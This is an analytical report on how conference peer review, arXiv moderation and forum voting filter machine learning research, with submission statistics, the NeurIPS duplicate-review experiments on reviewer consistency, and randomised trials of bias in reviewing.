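# Peer review, arXiv and forum voting as quality filters for machine learning research

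## How a paper is filtered: conference review, arXiv and forum votes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and three large ones set the standard for the field: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year and selects papers by peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication and advise the organisers on whether to accept it. Many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, as preprints, which are papers made public before, or without, peer review. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, can also post on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote posts up or down.

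Conferences, arXiv and forums each handle more work than anyone could read, and they filter it differently. A conference committee judges whether a paper is good enough to publish under the conference's name, while arXiv's moderators decide whether it may appear on the site. Forum voters affect how many people are likely to see it.

### Why a conference paper counts

In most sciences, researchers present work at a conference first and publish it in a journal later. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) call computer science conferences "a terminal publication venue", meaning that no journal article is expected to follow. Their paper, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studies large language models (LLMs) in reviewing at ICML 2026. Reviewers for computer science conferences read the full text rather than only an abstract, and researchers often rank leading conferences as equal to or above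 journals. Some papers appear in a journal first and at a conference afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) will give presentation slots at its December 2026 meeting to 88 papers that machine learning and statistics journals have already published.

In a post on its 2027 submission rules, ICLR's organisers explain why they review papers instead of letting anyone present a poster. Their main reason is that the field produces too much for any individual to read, so somebody has to pick out the findings that deserve wide attention. They add that authors make their work more robust when they expect it to be reviewed, and that acceptance gives a paper credibility with outsiders who cannot check its technical merit. Universities, companies and funders also use acceptance to help decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, since a paper's real influence often shows only years later.

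### One paper, from submission to decision

Suppose a group submits a paper to NeurIPS 2026. The conference's handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs describes every step (NeurIPS, 2026), and the other two conferences follow much the same order.

Authors submit a PDF through OpenReview, the online platform where the large machine learning conferences run their reviewing. The PDF contains at most nine pages of main text, plus references, any appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. It omits the authors' names because review is double-blind, which means the conference tells neither authors nor reviewers who the others are. Everyone involved lists recent employers, co-authors, supervisors and family ties in an OpenReview profile, so that the system can keep papers away from people with a conflict of interest. If a paper exceeds the page limit or reveals its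 authors, the organisers may desk-reject it, meaning they reject it without a decision based on reviews. ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in its 2026 round.

Reviewers next bid on submissions by marking the papers they would like to handle. Area chairs (ACs), who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend whether to accept or reject them, also bid. Software on OpenReview then assigns papers to each person, using the bids as one input. Reviewers who feel unqualified to judge a paper are supposed to tell the AC straight away, and some papers are reassigned during the first week.

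Three or four reviewers then normally read the paper independently. At NeurIPS, each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions, and rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), where scores of 4 or more favour acceptance, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but has not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, which often contains long proofs.

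ICML uses scales of the same length. For its 2026 round, Kim and colleagues report a mean score of about 3.3 out of 6 among papers in their main comparison, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so many papers were close to the border between rejection and acceptance. Mean confidence was about 3.6 out of 5. If ICML's reviewers understand confidence scores as NeurIPS defines them, the typical reviewer either did not check the details closely or was confident but not certain.

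Once the reviews are in, the area chair (AC) writes a meta-review, a short document that weighs them up. Until 2026, NeurIPS authors saw it only at the end of the process. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) announced a pilot in which authors see a first version before they reply to the reviews. In it, the AC tells them whether the paper is heading for acceptance, heading for rejection, or open. If it is open, the AC lists the objections that matter, such as a proof that may be wrong or a missing comparison with an existing method, so the authors can leave the rest alone. NeurIPS tells ACs that they should be ready to accept a paper if its authors deal successfully with every point on the list, but ACs may still find the answers insufficient.

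The authors can then respond with up to 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but may not upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. (ICLR does let authors update the manuscript during review.) Reviewers, AC and authors discuss the paper together, then the reviewers and AC continue in private. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some reviewers raised their scores simply to end the back-and-forth with persistent authors, then stayed silent or critical in the discussion with the AC. A higher score after the response may therefore mean that the authors met the objection or just that the reviewer was tired of the exchange.

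The AC revises the meta-review and recommends a decision. A senior area chair (SAC), who oversees about ten ACs at NeurIPS, goes through the recommendations with them and tries to keep their standards consistent. The SACs take the harder cases to the program chairs, who run the whole process and decide the final list of accepted papers.

Reviewers' scores do not determine whether a paper is accepted. According to NeurIPS, area chairs in 2025 often argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often agreed. In other cases, an area chair found a serious flaw after the authors had responded, the senior area chair found the evidence convincing, and the paper was rejected despite high ratings. Some of those authors complained, reasonably, that they had no chance to answer the new objection, which a journal editor could have sent to them. The chairs replied that another round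 of responses for everyone would add weeks to a schedule set by the conference date.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors can choose to make these public too. ICLR publishes every paper that has gone through the review process, including rejected ones, with the authors' names, and authors cannot opt out.

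### What arXiv and forum voters decide

arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper may appear. They check that a submission looks like scholarly work and belongs in the subject area the author picked, and a new author may first need an established one to vouch for them, but nobody at arXiv certifies that the results are right. The check comes before posting and is usually quick, so a preprint can be in circulation months before a conference reaches its verdict. The conferences have made their peace with this. NeurIPS does not reject a paper because a version with names on it is already online, and asks reviewers not to go looking for one. It also treats arXiv papers and published papers alike when it asks whether a submission is new. A preprint that no reviewer has ever seen can therefore count against a later paper's claim to originality, exactly as a journal article would.

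On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, posts are public before anyone votes on them. Readers vote a post up or down, and the votes add up to its karma (a points total). Posts with more karma get a better place on the page and stay there longer. Users who have earned more karma themselves can add or remove more points with each vote. Nobody is assigned to read a post, so a long technical piece may get few votes because few people finished it. Voters don't have to give reasons, so readers can't tell from the total whether voters rewarded a sound argument, a clear style or a conclusion they liked. A post that does badly is less visible, but it stays online and anyone with the link can read it.

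| | Who judges | When | On what question | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference review | Three or four reviewers, an AC, an SAC, the program chairs | Before publication, over about three months | Is the paper sound, clear, new and important enough? | Publication under the conference's name, or rejection |
| arXiv moderation | Moderators | Before posting, usually within days | Is this scholarly work in the right subject area? | The paper appears on the site or does not |
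| Forum votes | Any account holder who chooses to vote | After posting, with no closing date | Does this deserve more attention? | The post gains or loses visibility |

### The numbers, and who does the reviewing

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 (24.5%). ICML grew faster, from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. It accepted 26.6% of the 2026 papers. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions for its 2026 round, with 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

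Acceptance rates depend on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR reports that it accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after seeing their reviews. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that remained until the committee's decision. ICML's 26.6% rate also counts withdrawn papers as not accepted.

The reviewing load is easiest to work out for ICML 2026. In the main track, which takes ordinary research papers, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers, an average of 5.2 reviews per reviewer and 3.8 per paper. If a decent review takes six hours, a modest estimate for nine dense pages that may include proofs and large experiments, the total is about 545,000 hours, or some 300 years of full-time work. All of it had to fit within a process that ran from late January to the end of April. The 1,728 area chairs,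 counting both of the conference's tracks, had about 14 papers each.

Conferences also struggle to find reviewers with the right expertise. The NeurIPS chairs had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 ACs in 2025 (the meeting's fact sheet gives somewhat higher numbers for both; NeurIPS, 2025), but to reach those numbers they had to accept more self-nominated ACs, many of them new to the role. They also point out that topics now range from statistical physics to psychology, and that a fast-growing subject may have hardly any experts yet. ICLR argues more generally that a field of constant size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers, but that a field where newcomers far outnumber experts may never have enough, because newcomers can submit papers immediately but need years to become good judges of them. AI tools make the imbalance worse by letting people generate something that looks like a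 paper without being able to check its claims.

Conferences have responded by requiring authors to review. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026), each paper submitted to ICML 2026 had to name a qualified reciprocal reviewer, with some exceptions. A reciprocal reviewer is an author who must review other papers as a condition of submitting. Anyone with four or more submissions had to serve in some role, and reviewers or area chairs who neglected their duties risked desk rejection of all their own papers. NeurIPS temporarily withholds the reviews of an author's paper if that author is late in reviewing other papers. In 2025 it also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

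Reciprocal reviewing recruits reluctant reviewers, and it fails when none of a paper's authors is qualified to review. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. It desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. (A quarter of that 20% would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole round, so the two figures must rest on different totals.) For 2027, ICLR therefore allows each author at most one paper without a reciprocal reviewer, and at most 20 papers in total. The organisers admit that the rule could lead qualified reviewers to sell or give away their names as co-authors on work they had no part in.

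If the first figures for ICLR 2027 are roughly right, the caps have not kept submissions down. On 8 October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon of 60,000 submissions. He attached a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou gives a table ending at 55,972 and remarks that this exceeds all earlier ICLR rounds combined. Neither number is official, and some of the papers may drop out before review. Still, 55,972 would be nearly three times the 2026 figure. At the 2026 ratio of reviews to submissions, ICLR would need around 218,000 reviews, and at last year's load per person, about 52,000 people to write them. ICLR set the paper deadline for 25 September and the release of reviews for 5 November, less than six weeks later. NeurIPS gave no main-track count for 2026 in its October newsletter.

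### Reliability, validity, bias and manipulation

People who say that peer review fails often mean different things, and evidence for one complaint may be irrelevant to another.

Reliability is how much independent judges of the same paper agree. If one reviewer gives a paper 5 out of 6 and another, who has not seen the first review, gives it 2, reliability is low for that paper. Senior area chairs (SACs) try to raise reliability by comparing decisions across their area chairs (ACs).

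Validity is how closely a judgement tracks what it is meant to measure, so assessing it requires first defining that target. ICLR distinguishes correctness, which is whether convincing evidence supports the main claims, from significance, which is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. It considers correctness mostly objective, though laborious to check, and significance entirely subjective. Acceptance decisions would have validity as a measure of correctness if, for example, accepted papers later turned out to contain fewer errors than rejected ones.

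Disagreement between reviewers is more worrying when they are judging whether a paper is correct than when they are judging whether it is interesting. If one reviewer thinks a proof holds and another thinks it fails, at least one of them is mistaken. But perhaps neither is mistaken when they disagree about whether the theorem is interesting, and perfect agreement on that would require reviewers with identical tastes.

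Bias is a consistent skew in judgements caused by something that should not count. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly and favour papers on mainstream approaches, and tells them to try to correct for this. Such a bias may not show up as disagreement, because reviewers who all share it agree with one another more, which makes their judgements more reliable but less valid.

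Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change the outcome by some means other than a better paper. For instance, a reviewer might bid for a friend's submission in order to give it a high score. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs had evidence that some participants were not acting in good faith, so they relied less on bids and more on automatic matching. They believe this probably added noise to the reviews, but they accepted that in order to disrupt the cheating.

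Reliability limits validity, at least for correctness, because two committees that reach opposite verdicts on whether a proof holds cannot both be right. But reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw and checked whether human reviewers noticed it. Only one of 79 reviews identified the flaw. A second set of reviewers from the same pool would very probably have missed it too, so the two sets would have agreed closely on this point despite being wrong.

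## Experiments that reviewed the same papers twice

The most direct way to measure reliability is to have two committees review the same papers independently. NeurIPS has done this twice, in 2014 and 2021, with about a tenth of its submissions each time. In both years the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

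### How the organisers duplicated the papers

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the range of subjects. Each committee took its own copy of the papers through the whole review process. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates but the reviewers did not. Authors also knew, because they had to answer two sets of reviews. A paper was accepted to the conference if either committee chose it. Four papers dropped out before the end, leaving 166.

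The committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers. Before anyone saw the results, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers and hid it better. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The chairs assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each chosen paper, made a copy of the paper on OpenReview, and randomly divided the area chairs and reviewers between the two versions. The two area chairs always reported to different senior area chairs. If one committee invited an extra reviewer, the system barred that person from the other copy. The committees did not know about the experiment, and the copies carried the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions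 so that nobody could spot them. Authors learned of the experiment just before the first reviews came out and were told to answer each set separately and keep the experiment confidential.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
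| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after reading the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement, reasoning that authors mostly withdraw when the reviews are bad, which gives a disagreement rate of 23.0%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and finds that the committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764 papers, or 26.6%. The true rate for 2021 is probably between the two, because one of the committees might have accepted a few of the withdrawn papers.

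### Why 23% and 50% are the same result

A split rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two committees independently accepted each paper at random with probability *p*, the chance that only the first would accept it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the same is true for the second, so they would split on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the papers. In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 of 882 papers, an average rate of 0.227, at which random decisions would split on 35.1%. The real committees split on 23.0%, so review removed about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

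Critics of peer review usually quote the 50% figure for arbitrariness, the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would have rejected. It comes from the same 203 split papers as the 23% figure, though it sounds far worse. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and each split paper received exactly one, so arbitrariness is 203 divided by 401, or 50.6%. The 23.0% is 203 divided by all 882 papers. In general, arbitrariness equals the split rate divided by 2*p*, where *p* is the acceptance rate. For the coin-tossing committees it would be 1 − *p*, or 77.3%, so the real committees again do about a third better than chance.

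The split rate looks milder because most papers fail, and two committees that both reject most papers will agree often whatever their judgement is worth. If each accepted 1% of papers by coin toss, they would agree on 98% of all papers and yet 99% of their acceptances would be arbitrary. Which number matters depends on who is asking. An author about to submit faces a 23% chance that two committees would differ. Someone looking at an accepted paper in the conference hall should expect that a rerun would have rejected it about half the time. For an author who has just received a rejection, the relevant number is 14.9%, the chance that the other committee would have said yes. (This gives authors some reason to submit a rejected paper again.)

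The figures are also easy to misquote. Huang points out that 50.6% was the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed in the 2014 experiment and the share that it overturned in the 2021 experiment.

The 2014 committees accepted only 43 and 44 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share of one committee's acceptances confirmed by the other could plausibly lie between 38% and 64%. For the larger 2021 sample, Huang gives a narrower range of 43% to 55%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier while the conference grew more than fivefold, but the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in either direction.

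### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs in 2021 marked whether a decision could easily move up or down a grade, and if such near misses count as agreement, the split rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. After the decisions, the program chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's file on papers where the two had differed, and received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the replies, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right.

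Some disagreements between the two committees were more serious. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts. In other cases, one committee failed to catch a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had found.

Reviewers' written comments overlapped even less than their verdicts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an LLM to break the reviews of 298 of the duplicated papers into separate claims. Only 34.3% of the claims made by reviewers on one committee also came up on the other. Two reviewers can both be right about different weaknesses, but the researchers also found that the paper clearly contradicted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, those that a reader can settle by looking at the paper. An LLM judged this from the final version of each paper,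 so it will have marked some criticisms as false because the authors had since fixed the problem. The share of mistaken criticisms at the time of review was probably lower.

### Splitting a score into its parts

To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence treated every score in 2014 as a sum:

*y* = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *y* is the score a reviewer gives a paper on a scale from 1 to 10, and *f* is the quality of the paper. The offset *b* is the reviewer's tendency to score all papers high or low, and *e* is the reviewer's private opinion of this paper. The variances estimated from about 6,000 scores were 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer offset and 1.27 for private opinion.

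Chairs can calibrate scores by estimating each reviewer's offset and subtracting it. About half of the variation in the calibrated scores comes from paper quality and half from private opinion. Private opinion has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the gap between two reviewers' calibrated scores for the same paper has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. For comparison, a 5 on the 2014 scale meant just below the bar and a 7 meant a good paper. "Quality" in this model is only what a paper's reviewers have in common, including any shared bias.

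The model fits the experiment less well than Cortes and Lawrence suggest. It implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two single reviewers of the same paper. They call this consistent with the correlation they observed between the two committees, which was 0.55 with a standard error of 0.065. But the observed figure is a correlation between average scores, usually over three reviewers, and averaging cancels out much of the private opinion. With three reviewers, the variance of private opinion drops from 1.27 to 0.42, so the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75, which is about three standard errors above the observed figure. This second calculation is not in their paper, whose appendices set out the model for single scores only.

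The 2021 committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.586 across 882 papers, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Poor calibration cannot explain much either, because by the same arithmetic, leaving all the offsets in the scores would lower the expected correlation only to 0.72.

The most likely cause is something that reviewers on one committee share with each other but not with the other committee. Reviewers who discuss a paper tend to move their scores closer together, and the model then counts that agreement as paper quality. Huang gives this as a reason why his similar model of ICLR scores overstates how consistent committees are. Discussion may explain only part of the 2014 result, since Cortes and Lawrence's write-up of the calibration is dated 2 August, two days before authors could respond to reviews. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee also had similar backgrounds.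 Whatever the cause, about a quarter of the 1.28 would have to come from the committee rather than the paper to bring the correlation down to 0.55 (again a calculation that Cortes and Lawrence do not make).

The gap matters because people often cite this model to claim that half of a review score is subjective, and the committees' actual agreement suggests a larger share. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) worked backwards from the observed 0.55 and found that the variance of reviewer noise must be 2.45 times that of quality, whereas the ratio in Cortes and Lawrence's fit is about 1. A ratio of 2.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.29 between single reviewers on different committees. Huang's estimate of this correlation from the 2021 data is 0.26 if papers had four reviewers and 0.32 if they had three.

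The lower figure also predicts the decisions better. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with half-subjective scores and three reviewers per paper, the second committee accepted 61% to 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The real share was 50%, and they attribute the difference to sampling error and the simplicity of their simulation. Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation gives 50.5%, a number they did not fit to the data. If Arbuzov and colleagues are right about the noise, a conference would need seven or eight independent reviews per paper to reach the correlation of 0.75 that Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply for three reviews.

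### Stricter selection is more arbitrary

The 2021 data suggest that accepting fewer papers in order to raise quality would make decisions more arbitrary. NeurIPS selects a small share of its accepted papers as orals, which get a full talk, or as spotlights, a lesser distinction. One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other recommended 25, with 3 in common. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues also report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, their first account of the results, that more than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were papers that the other rejected.

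The area chairs noted which decisions could change, so other cut-offs can also be tested. The coin-toss column in the table is 1 − *p*.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Arbitrariness | With coin tosses | Improvement on coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| Without posters marked as weakest | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| As the committees recommended | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
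| With rejects marked as strongest | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

Part of the rise in arbitrariness occurs because even random selection becomes more arbitrary as the acceptance rate falls. But the committees' advantage over random selection also shrinks, from 35% to 8%. Accepting a larger share of papers would make decisions less arbitrary in absolute terms but would not increase the committees' advantage over chance.

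Orals and spotlights may be a special case, because chairs choose them partly for their interest to a broad audience and not only for their quality. Arbuzov and colleagues read from a chart in the 2021 paper by Beygelzimer and colleagues that picking the same number of papers by average review score alone would have given an overlap of about 25%, compared with the actual 11%. The chairs' judgement therefore seems to have added much of the disagreement over the best papers, though selections based on scores alone would still have differed on most of them.

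In 2025, people argued publicly about where NeurIPS had set its cut-off for acceptance. An anonymous Reddit post, presented as coming from a senior area chair, claimed that the organisers had rejected about 400 papers for lack of room at the venue after reviewers and area chairs had approved them. The program chairs replied that space "ultimately played a negligible role". They said that they had accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold and that the acceptance rate was in line with earlier years. They attributed the late rejections to flaws that area chairs had found.

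The two accounts may be closer than they look. The program chairs also say that they told senior area chairs about the space limit and monitored it closely. A senior area chair who had heard this could easily have assumed that any later cut was made to save space. The program chairs did not say how many recommendations for acceptance they overturned, so outsiders can't settle the question.

If the figure of 400 is right, accepting those papers would have raised the acceptance rate from 24.5% to 26.4%. The 2021 evidence suggests that this would have barely changed how arbitrary the conference's decisions were overall, though it would have mattered a great deal to the authors, who had reason to expect their papers to be accepted.

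### Authors disagree about their own papers

A survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors suggests that rushed reviewers and reviewers working outside their field are not the only reason for inconsistency between reviews, because authors also predict the fate of their own papers poorly. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors shortly after the submission deadline to estimate the chance that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers. The question included the recent acceptance rate, about 21%. The median answer was 70%, nearly three times the 25.8% of papers that NeurIPS accepted, and more than 5% of the answers were 100%. Forecasts of up to about 35% were quite accurate, but above that level higher forecasts did not go with a better chance of acceptance.

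The researchers also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, compared with half the time for random rankings, so an author's disagreement with the decisions is not necessarily evidence against the reviewers.

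Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer will, so haste and ignorance are unlikely to explain their disagreement. They may disagree because each favours the paper she led, or because two papers by the same group are close in merit. Still, if the people who wrote two papers often can't agree on which is better, a conference shouldn't expect three reviewers to agree much more often.

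Authors seem to have taken at least some of the reviews seriously. After reading them, over 30% of respondents said they thought more highly of their own paper, for both accepted and rejected papers. All of these results come from volunteers, who answered the question about acceptance for 26.7% of possible author-paper pairs and the question about the effect of the reviews for only 12.3%. Authors seem to have been about as likely to answer the first question whether or not NeurIPS later accepted their paper, since 27% of the answers concerned accepted papers, close to the overall acceptance rate.

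### Limits of the experiments

Duplicating a paper changes how people treat it. Authors in 2021 knew they had two chances, and some put their effort into the more promising one. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. NeurIPS accepted two of those 50, so complete neglect of one copy can explain almost none of the 203 splits. Milder neglect may explain more. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that it lowered the acceptance rate for duplicated papers, which was 22.7%, compared with 25.8% for the rest. In 2014, area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment and may have been more lenient with them. The committees accepted a slightly higher share of these papers than of the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

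The results are also getting old. Huang's October 2026 review of the evidence lists no direct measurement since 2021. NeurIPS submissions have grown from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, and LLMs have changed how people write papers and reviews. One obstacle to repeating the experiments is the extra work for reviewers, who are already in short supply. Sending a tenth of the 2026 submissions to a second group of three reviewers each would require more than 9,000 extra reviews.

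Huang estimates the noise from ICLR's public scores between 2017 and 2025 instead of running a new experiment. He concludes that a new set of reviewers would change 20% to 25% of decisions, with no reliable trend over the nine years. But when he tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted that the committees would split on 21.9% of papers, and they had split on 26.6%. His estimates for ICLR may well be too low too.

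Neither experiment can show which committee was right. Even perfect agreement would not show that, because, in an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would never disagree. Cortes and Lawrence later looked for a better test in citations to the papers. They also argue that some disagreement is useful, because if every committee made the same mistakes, a certain kind of paper would never be accepted anywhere. An unusual paper that half of all reviewers dislike has a fair chance with a different committee, but none if all committees follow the majority taste.

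This is a good argument for tolerating disagreement about originality or importance, although the same luck gets weak papers accepted. It does not apply to the incorrect proofs that only one committee noticed in 2021.

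## Randomised trials of what sways human reviewers

The duplicated NeurIPS reviews showed how often committees disagree, but not what influences a reviewer's judgement. Researchers study that with randomised trials, in which they change one thing, such as whether reviewers see the authors' names, for a random half of the reviewers or papers and compare the results. Between 2016 and 2022, four such trials tested the effects of author names, a record of past rejection, the order of speaking in discussions, and the length of reviews. Three found an effect. The discussion trial found none, but it was the only one to measure whether papers were more likely to be accepted.

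### Author names and affiliations

The ACM International Conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) had always used single-blind review, in which reviewers see who wrote a paper but authors don't learn who reviewed it. Before deciding whether to hide authors' names, the 2017 program chairs ran a trial, which Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. The chairs randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups. The papers carried no names, and only one group could see authors' names and affiliations on the conference's reviewing site. The chairs assigned two reviewers from each group to each paper, and 500 papers remained at the end.

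Tomkins and colleagues then estimated how certain features of a paper changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance, after adjusting for the ratings that double-blind reviewers had given the same paper. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.)

| Feature of the paper | Share of papers | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 18% | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
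| Famous author | 16% | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| From a top university | 27% | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| From the reviewer's country | 29% | 1.15 | 0.71 to 1.86 |
| At least one female author | 44% | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

"Famous" here means having at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications in all, and the top companies are Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. For a paper of average quality with none of the features in the model, the estimates imply that a single-blind reviewer has a 14% chance of recommending acceptance. That chance rises to 21% if the paper has a famous author, or to 25% if it has an author at a top company. The result for female authors could be due to chance. Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier studies and found a significant overall penalty for female authors, but some of the earlier studies were not experiments.

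The estimates may be somewhat too high. Even with reviewers randomised, famous authors' papers may differ in quality from everyone else's, so the analysis has to adjust for quality. Its measure of quality is noisy, since the ratings of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, the adjustment removes only part of that advantage and the rest inflates the estimated bias. Directly comparing the scores that the two groups of reviewers gave famous authors' papers would avoid the problem.

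Reviewers also partly chose what they read. Those who saw authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some of their extra enthusiasm may therefore come from choosing papers by people whose work they already liked.

Earlier trials that Tomkins and colleagues review give stronger evidence for an effect of fame than for an effect of institution. In one, 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal judged an invented manuscript that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors, and those who saw the names were more favourable. But when Rebecca Blank randomised whether reviewers of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* knew who the authors were, authors at the top institutions did about equally well either way, while those at middling institutions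 did better when reviewers knew.

Single-blind review may get famous authors' papers accepted, as people often conclude from the WSDM trial, but the trial didn't show this. It ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, and from then on every reviewer could see the authors' names. The trial also didn't show that single-blind reviewers were wrong, because an author's record might help predict whether a paper is sound. The objection to single-blind review is that it is unfair, since an unknown author with the same paper would get lower scores.

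WSDM switched to double-blind review after the trial, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR already use it. The trial itself tested this remedy, at least for scores. However, reviewers may work out who wrote a paper even when there is no preprint. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with 100 or more publications. Every famous author in the WSDM trial had at least 100. Human reviewers often guess wrong, but if they guess at all well, double-blind review protects least against the bias towards famous authors.

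### A label saying that another conference rejected the paper

Some conferences have asked authors to declare earlier rejections, partly so that reviewers can see whether the authors fixed the old problems. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how knowing about an earlier rejection affects a reviewer who has not yet read the paper. They invited students, mostly from five leading US universities, to write one review for a chance to join the ICML 2020 reviewer pool. Each participant reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine learning papers. For a random half of the participants, a checklist on the first page included a line saying that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The participants did not know that this line was part of an experiment.

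The 65 reviewers who saw the label gave overall scores 0.78 points lower, out of 10, than the 68 who did not (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the interval may be too narrow because each paper had only about seven reviews. Their significance test does not have this weakness, and its p-value of 0.036 means that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the label had no effect. This is fairly good evidence that the label lowers scores, but the size of the effect is less certain.

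A reviewer has some reason to mark a paper down for an earlier rejection, since papers that one of two NeurIPS committees rejected in 2021 did worse than average with the other. But she should learn far more from reading the paper than from the earlier decision. If she relies on that decision anyway, a paper rejected through bad luck at one conference is more likely to be rejected at the next, and the second review is no longer an independent check on the first.

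Nearly all the participants were students or recent graduates, so the trial doesn't show that reviewers in general are biased against resubmissions, though it is often taken to. More experienced reviewers might ignore the label or trust it more. Novices still matter at large conferences. Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that about 35% of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior people who had put themselves forward, and every submission had at least one. If one of a paper's three reviewers reacts to the label and the others don't, its average score falls by 0.26 points.

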